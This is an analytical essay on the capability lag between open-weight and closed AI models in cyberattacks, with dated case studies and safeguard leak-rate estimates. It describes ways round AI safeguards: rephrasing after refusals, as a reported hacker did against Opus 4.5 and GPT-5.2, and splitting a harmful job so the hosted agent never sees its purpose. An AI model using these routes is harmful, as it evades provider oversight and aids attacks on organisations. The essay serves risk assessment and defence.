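Using a stronger worker model can improve results more than adding a good adviser. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that advice from Claude Opus 4.6 raised the BrowseComp score of Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, from 19.7% to 41.2%. But the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 scored well above 41.2% without advice. On a set of programming tasks, the same adviser added only 2.7 percentage points to Sonnet's score. For someone with a local model, the next open-weight release might therefore help more than a hosted adviser.

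### Better tools around the local model

The software that runs a model can also provide some of what a coordinator does, since it supplies the model's tools, keeps notes and determines when to try again. Security testers have some evidence that a better set-up closes part of the gap between open-weight and closed models. For example, dualuse's testers used two open-weight models to match the performance of Opus 4.7, though the pair also had twice the token budget.

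Research on ordinary work suggests that the effect varies from model to model. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compares six models on eight kinds of office task, before and after a change to the software around them. Of the 48 scores, 30 rose, 11 barely changed and seven fell, all among the three smaller models. More elaborate software may give a weak model too much to keep track of.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about data and found that weaker agents generally gained more from orchestration. But GPT-5.5 gained 35 points and a Gemini model gained less than one, although both started at about the same level. GPT-5.5 had often answered without looking anything up, and orchestration corrected that. Better orchestration software might therefore improve an open-weight model a lot if the model fails for a similar reason, but it may do nothing if the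 model lacks a skill.

Anyone can run such software without a hosted agent, so these gains raise U and don't count as a benefit of delegation.

### When the hosted agent refuses one step

Suppose a job has three steps that must all succeed. The hosted agent completes the first and third 90% of the time but refuses the second, so it never finishes the job alone. The local model refuses nothing. The gain from pairing them depends on which steps the local model is likely to fail.

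| | Local model, step 1 | Local model, step 2 (refused by the hosted agent) | Local model, step 3 | Local model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused step is easy | 40% | 90% | 40% | 14% | 73% |
| Refused step is the hardest | 80% | 20% | 80% | 13% | 16% |

The local model finishes about equally often in both cases, but delegation adds 59 percentage points in the first and only three in the second. The pair can't succeed more often than the local model completes the refused step, unless the hosted agent helps with that step. Even a perfect coordinator would raise the success rate in the second case only to 20%.

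Exploit building looks more like the second case. Leading providers block most of it, and it is one of the skills where open-weight models trail furthest. Bulk fraud fits neither row, because a local model can already write the messages and little hard work is left for a coordinator. In biology, a person who wants one expert question answered has no long job for a coordinator to divide.

A stronger coordinator's effect on attacks against whole networks is less clear, because AISI's results don't show whether local models stall because they plan poorly, which a coordinator might fix, or because they lack a skill.

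### What the hosted agent has to see

The example assumes that the hosted agent does its two steps without recognising their purpose. If it recognises it and stops nine times in ten, and the person then uses the local model instead, the pair's success rate in the first case drops from 73% to about 20%. Delegation then adds six percentage points instead of 59.

In the experiments with large gains, the strong model had enough information to identify the task. GPT-4o received the question but not the document. Anthropic's lead agent starts from the user's full request, and the Gemini adviser received the task and the work so far each time the cheaper model consulted it. A hosted agent given the same information about a harmful task could refuse, and the provider's classifiers could flag the exchange.

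In the bug-fixing results, a plan at the start closed only 14% of the gap, while advice during the job closed 68%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the adviser repeatedly examining the work, often when it was nearly finished. On a blocked task, that would mean showing the provider the harmful product. An attacker may be able to check an exploit by running it, but would still need an adviser to work out why it failed.

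A coordinator would probably give worse help if it weren't told the purpose of the work. *AOrchestra* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the background information a coordinator passed to its subagents. On the easiest tasks, subagents succeeded 100% of the time with selected background and 89% with none. On medium-difficulty tasks, the rates were 89% and 81%. The percentages imply about 19 tasks in the first group and 27 in the second, so each difference amounts to two tasks. The experiment withheld information from subagents, whereas a person hiding a harmful purpose would withhold it from the coordinator. The coordinator probably needs it more, because it has to decide the steps.

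### How far delegation shortens the lag

The lag of a local model alone overstates how far behind a pair is. If success rates rise steadily over a lag of L months, a pair that closes a share g of the gap trails by about

L × (1 − g)

If the lag is six months, closing 44% of the gap would leave the pair about 3.4 months behind, and closing 81% would leave it about 1.1 months behind. But those shares come from tasks the stronger model could have done alone. On a blocked task, the pair can't succeed until an open-weight model can do the refused step, so the pair's lag is at least the lag on that step, however good the coordinator is.

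A hosted agent and a local model working together could have a capability now that looks a year away for the local model alone, provided open-weight models can already do the step the hosted agent refuses and the hosted agent cooperates with the rest. Delegation doesn't make the capability available any sooner if the refused step is the last one that open-weight models learn to do.

A better hosted agent may also increase what people can do with local models they already have. In the first row of the three-step example, if the hosted agent improved from 90% to 100% on each of its two steps, the pair's success rate would rise from 73% to 90% without any new open-weight release. Providers can limit this effect by getting better at recognising the harmful job as a whole.

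### Measurements that are missing

Researchers have found pairs of models that could do harmful tasks neither model did alone. This shows that delegation can add capability, but not how much it adds with current models and safeguards. No public measurements appear to break down the capability such pairs add on dangerous tasks by domain and by the size of the lag.

The testing institutes could produce these results. They already run open-weight and closed models on the same simulated networks, though usually with some of the closed models' safeguards off. They would also need to test the hosted agent with its normal safeguards, the local model with the same tools and token budget, and the two together. Repeating the tests with open-weight models of different ages would show how quickly the benefit of pairing the models shrinks as the lag grows. A detailed account of a successful pair could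 help attackers, but the institutes could publish the success rates without explaining how the models divided the work.

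## Dating when a blocked capability becomes available: worked cases

A blocked capability becomes available without safeguards at about t + L, where t is the date a closed model first has it and L is the capability lag. In four cases from 2026, this date is usually easier to estimate than how much capability a local model adds, which depends on q, the leak rate of hosted safeguards.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5.2

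OpenAI's safety framework sets two danger thresholds for cyberattack skill, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, though it did so as a precaution and had not established that the model reached the threshold. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 131 days later, and AISI found the two models about equally good at short cyberattack tasks. The lag, L, for those tasks was therefore 4.3 months.

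The date is later for long attacks. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Adding seven months to 5 February gives early September. "High" capability therefore has at least two arrival dates, nearly three months apart, depending on the kind of attack.

Whether GLM-5.2 added anything in June is a separate question. Anyone with an account could use most of GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities when it came out, and older hosted models seem to have been at least as lenient. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he rephrased the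 request and continued.

For that hacker, q was close to 1. If GPT-5.3-Codex blocked equally few attempts, a person could already get about as much from it as from GLM-5.2, so the local model added almost nothing to the success rate. If OpenAI had blocked nine attempts in ten, GLM-5.2 would have added about nine-tenths of its own success rate on the same day.

GLM-5.2 did offer secrecy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging deterred attackers from using hosted models, because investigators could later recover their methods and targets from the provider's records. A group with eight Nvidia H200 processors can now run GLM-5.2 without leaving such records. Logging didn't deter the hacker in Uren's account, but it might have deterred more careful criminals.

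### Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release. That month the model completed UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the same attack once in ten attempts. If t is 7 April and the weights came out on schedule, the lag L was about 3.6 months.

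Counting a single completion as a match is generous, because the best closed models finished six or seven times in ten and Kimi K3 still couldn't build complete exploits.

The exploit gap closed about a month later, at least against Mythos Preview. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in about 12% of attempts, nearly as often as Mythos Preview, so the lag was 4.7 months. On a second, internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. Kumari reports that neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 had done so in any of them.

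The break-even leak rates were about 0.15 for Kimi K3's network attack and 0.25 for GLM-5.3's exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple bypass techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models in its tests. Anthropic was testing its own product, but if the result is right, the leak rate q is near zero for someone who relies on those techniques. Using GLM-5.3 would then raise that person's success rate on exploits by about 12 percentage points, which is nearly the model's full success rate.

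Most of that gain might not require local hardware. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If hosted copies of GLM-5.3 are as easy to bypass, a customer succeeds in at least 64% of 12%, or about 8% of attempts, and a local copy adds at most four points. The hosted copies still depend on the published weights, which let any hosting company sell the model.

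Hardware was a fairly weak limit in this case. Kumari describes a second Anthropic test with GLM-5.3 Flash, which fits on a workstation costing about $10,000. Given public information about two known flaws, Flash combined them into a working Chrome exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The same work cost $20.40 through Z.AI's service. One demonstration with known flaws doesn't establish how often Flash would succeed.

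Removing the refusals probably doesn't change the result much either. Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, and Kumari reports that the altered copy could still do most of its normal tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level. No tests yet show an open-weight model matching Astra on cyberattack tasks, so the dates below are projections. They assume that the lag stays the same and that a developer that reaches Astra's level publishes the weights.

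| Assumed lag | Astra's level available to download | Where the lag comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 January 2027 | Short cyberattack tasks, and the US estimate for GLM-5.3 |
| 7 months | 1 April 2027 | AISI's simulated networks, and the upper end of Epoch's cyber estimate |
| 10 months | 1 July 2027 | The upper end of AISI's 2025 results, and of tests with private questions |

The April date is the most reasonable single guess for long attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, and Astra's advantage is largest on sustained work. jyn.dev, a software developer's blog, puts the usual lag of Z.AI's models at three to six months but expects an open-weight model at Astra's level by September 2027, which leaves a wide margin for delay.

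Kimi K3.1 Pro already scores slightly higher than Astra on a general index, but the original Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits that this score is a poor reason to choose an earlier date.

How much a local model would add on that date depends on how well the safeguards on hosted Astra work until then. On Irregular's 226 open-ended security challenges, Astra solved 86 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table assumes that these figures represent the models without safeguards and that a person using hosted Astra can solve a share q of the 86. It uses three leak rates from OpenAI's refusal tests.

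| Leak rate (q) | Solved through hosted Astra | Added by a local model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol | Added by a local model as good as Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1 | 33 | 85 |
| 0.085 | 7 | 27 | 79 |
| 0.41 | 35 | 0 | 51 |

With strong safeguards, a local model adds capability well before it matches Astra. When q is 0.085, it needs to solve only eight challenges. With weak safeguards, even a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol adds none, because persisting with hosted Astra works slightly better.

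Someone with less hardware has to wait longer. If the general lags for small models also apply to cyberattacks, a model that runs on a workstation would reach Astra's level between January and May 2027, and one that runs on a gaming graphics card would reach it between March and September 2027. Both ranges are probably too early, because small models seem to do worse on long agentic jobs than on general tests.

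### An ordinary coding task

Providers allow ordinary programming, so q is close to 1, and a local model would have to beat the best hosted model to raise the success rate.

GLM-5.3 came fairly close to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. KrASIA reports that it ranked second, behind Fable 5, with an average rank of 4.50 compared with 2.88. Because GLM-5.3 was still behind, it added no capability. A shorter lag or better hardware would not change that unless the open-weight model took the lead.

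Mistaken blocks could let a local model add a little capability. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even if Fable 5 had failed in all of those, a local model would need at least 95% of Fable 5's success rate in the other sessions to be the better choice. That threshold was probably higher by November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did.

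A provider can also withdraw a service. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that in June the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended it worldwide. Other hosted models could still do ordinary coding, so the success rate without a local model fell only to that of the next-best service. A company that had built its product around Fable 5 would have lost more, which is a good reason to keep a local model available but has little to do with dangerous capability.

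### The input that matters most

The table shows how each case changes when one input changes. Where that input is the lag, the table gives the dates the assumed lag implies, even for capabilities that have already arrived.

| Case | Lag of 4 or 10 months | Leak rate near 0 or near 1 | Graphics card (lag of 6 to 12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, short tasks | June or December 2026 | Adds nearly all of U, or nothing | August 2026 to February 2027 |
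| Mythos Preview | August 2026 or February 2027 | Adds nearly all of U, or nothing | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | January or July 2027 | Adds nearly all of U, or nothing | March to September 2027 |
| Ordinary coding | Adds nothing either way | Near 1 in practice, so adds nothing | Adds nothing |

The leak rate matters most because changing it can remove the added capability entirely, while changing the lag by six months only moves a date by six months.

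The lag matters more when the question is about a particular day. In July 2026, Kimi K3 added no complete exploits on ExploitBench at any leak rate, because it could not build them. Two months later, what GLM-5.3 added depended mainly on q.

Hardware matters least for anyone willing to rent a server. Saxe expects criminals to sell access to unrestricted open-weight models, much as they now sell malware and stolen passwords. If that happens, a person with a laptop could use the largest of these models without safeguards. But they would have to trust a criminal with their requests, which would remove some of the secrecy that makes a private copy attractive.

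### Distillation and computing power

The projected dates for Astra assume that the lag stays the same, but several things could change it. One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It can shorten the lag because the developer can collect good answers instead of discovering how to produce them. But the developer can collect only answers that the stronger model's provider allows, so distillation should shorten the lag more for permitted tasks than for blocked ones. Outside developers also can't distill a model that only its own company can use.

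Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 processors, which are subject to US export controls. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak exploit results support the distillation claim.

A developer that had trained its model little on exploits would also get this pattern of scores. Fable came out in early June, so Moonshot had only about five weeks to collect its answers and train on them before launching Kimi K3. That might be enough time for the last stage of training, but not for building the model. The allegation remains unproven, and The Decoder's account includes no reply from Moonshot.

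A shortage of advanced chips could lengthen the lag. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese developers lack the best chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, limits on Chinese developers also limit what people can download.

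GLM-5.3 is evidence against a tight limit. According to eWeek, Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and its ExploitBench score was more than twice the 24% that the two government institutes had measured for GLM-5.2. Different testing methods may explain some of the gap, but GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits, which neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had done.

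Further training still uses computing power, and its gains on any one base model may run out. If they do, Z.AI would have to train a larger model, and a chip shortage would matter more. Hamal's argument may therefore be right about 2027, even though it was a poor guide to the summer of 2026.

Extrapolating from past progress doesn't settle the matter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months, with time horizons doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates the closed models' lead is 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, and it shrinks each month by

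1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings

The lead would disappear in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, and the estimate probably relies on old results, because METR added no open-weight models between November 2025 and May 2026. Mozilla also observes, more usefully, that the gap resets with each release cycle, so any single measurement depends on its timing.

### Models that developers hold back

If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis assumes, GLM-5.3 was about 6.4 months behind it on exploits, compared with 4.7 months when counted from the April announcement. If closed developers start waiting longer to announce their models, the lag counted from announcements will shrink even if open-weight developers aren't catching up.

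Open-weight developers can also withhold a model's weights. TecAdmin lists eight major models released between 9 and 18 November 2026, including Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the eight can be downloaded. They include Qwen4-Max from Alibaba, which has published the weights of many earlier Qwen models. If other Chinese developers also keep their best models closed, the lag will lengthen even if those models are good.

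Z.AI's two-week safety delay of GLM-5.3 was much milder. It was only a few days longer than Moonshot's ordinary gap between launching a model and publishing its weights, which was planned at 11 days for Kimi K3 and took 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Baptista and Chen quote the view that the delay shows Chinese management of open-weight risks becoming more sophisticated, but they also report critics' doubts about enforcing safeguards after release. Fasano and colleagues' bypass results suggest that the critics were right about the safeguards. According to Axios, Z.AI said publicly that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models. The two-week delay hardly changes any of the projected dates, though a delay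 of several months would have added meaningfully to the lag.

A legal limit on open weights could lengthen the lag more, but by the autumn none was close to being adopted. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones. jyn.dev argues that banning copies of GLM-5.3 Flash would fail because they would reappear on file-sharing sites. That argument is persuasive for weights that are already public. A rule that stopped developers from publishing weights could work, but a US rule wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish the leading models.

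### What the interval is worth

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Some evidence suggests that defenders used this time after Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say trusted organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a rise in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos and considers it a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale.

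Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) uses GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits to show that a published fix can help attackers until the browser's 200 million users receive it. A defender who finds more flaws and publishes more fixes therefore also gives attackers more to work from, unless the updates arrive quickly.

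Suppose an organisation needs two months to install an important security update. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, software developers have two months to find and fix the flaw in time for the organisation to install the update before open-weight models catch up, and a seven-month lag gives them five. A few months' difference in the lag can therefore matter a great deal to defenders, even though the capability arrives either way. Neither lag protects an organisation that takes a year to install updates.

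Uren instead concludes from the same trend that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models from criminals and prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer. He argues that open-weight models are already good enough for routine hacking and that safeguards can't distinguish an attacker from a legitimate tester without knowing the user's intent. He thinks the hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which is small enough to run at home.

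Uren's example is strong evidence about routine hacking, though he didn't test Qwen 3.6 on those attacks, and weaker evidence about the hardest work. A month after he published his article on 26 June, the leading closed models could still build complete exploits that Kimi K3 couldn't, so restricting them still withheld some capability. Uren was premature rather than wrong about Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 nearly matched about two months after the article. Even an advantage that lasts less than five months can be worth having if defenders use it to fix thousands of flaws.

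Saxe objects to restriction because it keeps the best tools from defenders. He thinks it is backwards to restrict a monitored hosted model while an unmonitored local one stays available. His argument is strongest for small security teams without approved access, and weaker for organisations in Glasswing and similar programmes, which get the restricted models. Widening those programmes would address much of his objection without giving attackers the same access.

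Others find the remaining US lead reassuring. The Decoder notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in cyber skill since early 2025, and GLM-5.3 did not change that. Hamal makes a similar point about chips and data. Such a lead means approved defenders can have better tools than attackers who use open-weight models.

Astra's superiority doesn't make an older capability safe. Someone attacking an unpatched Firefox browser needs only a model that can build that exploit, and a better model makes no difference unless the defender has used it. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the case doesn't prove that open weights were responsible, but it does suggest that attackers are willing to use what is available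 rather than wait for the best model.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks open models can favour defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this is overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can. Delangue's argument works best for large online services that can update every user at once. For a hospital with old equipment and few security staff, even a seven-month lag may be too short.
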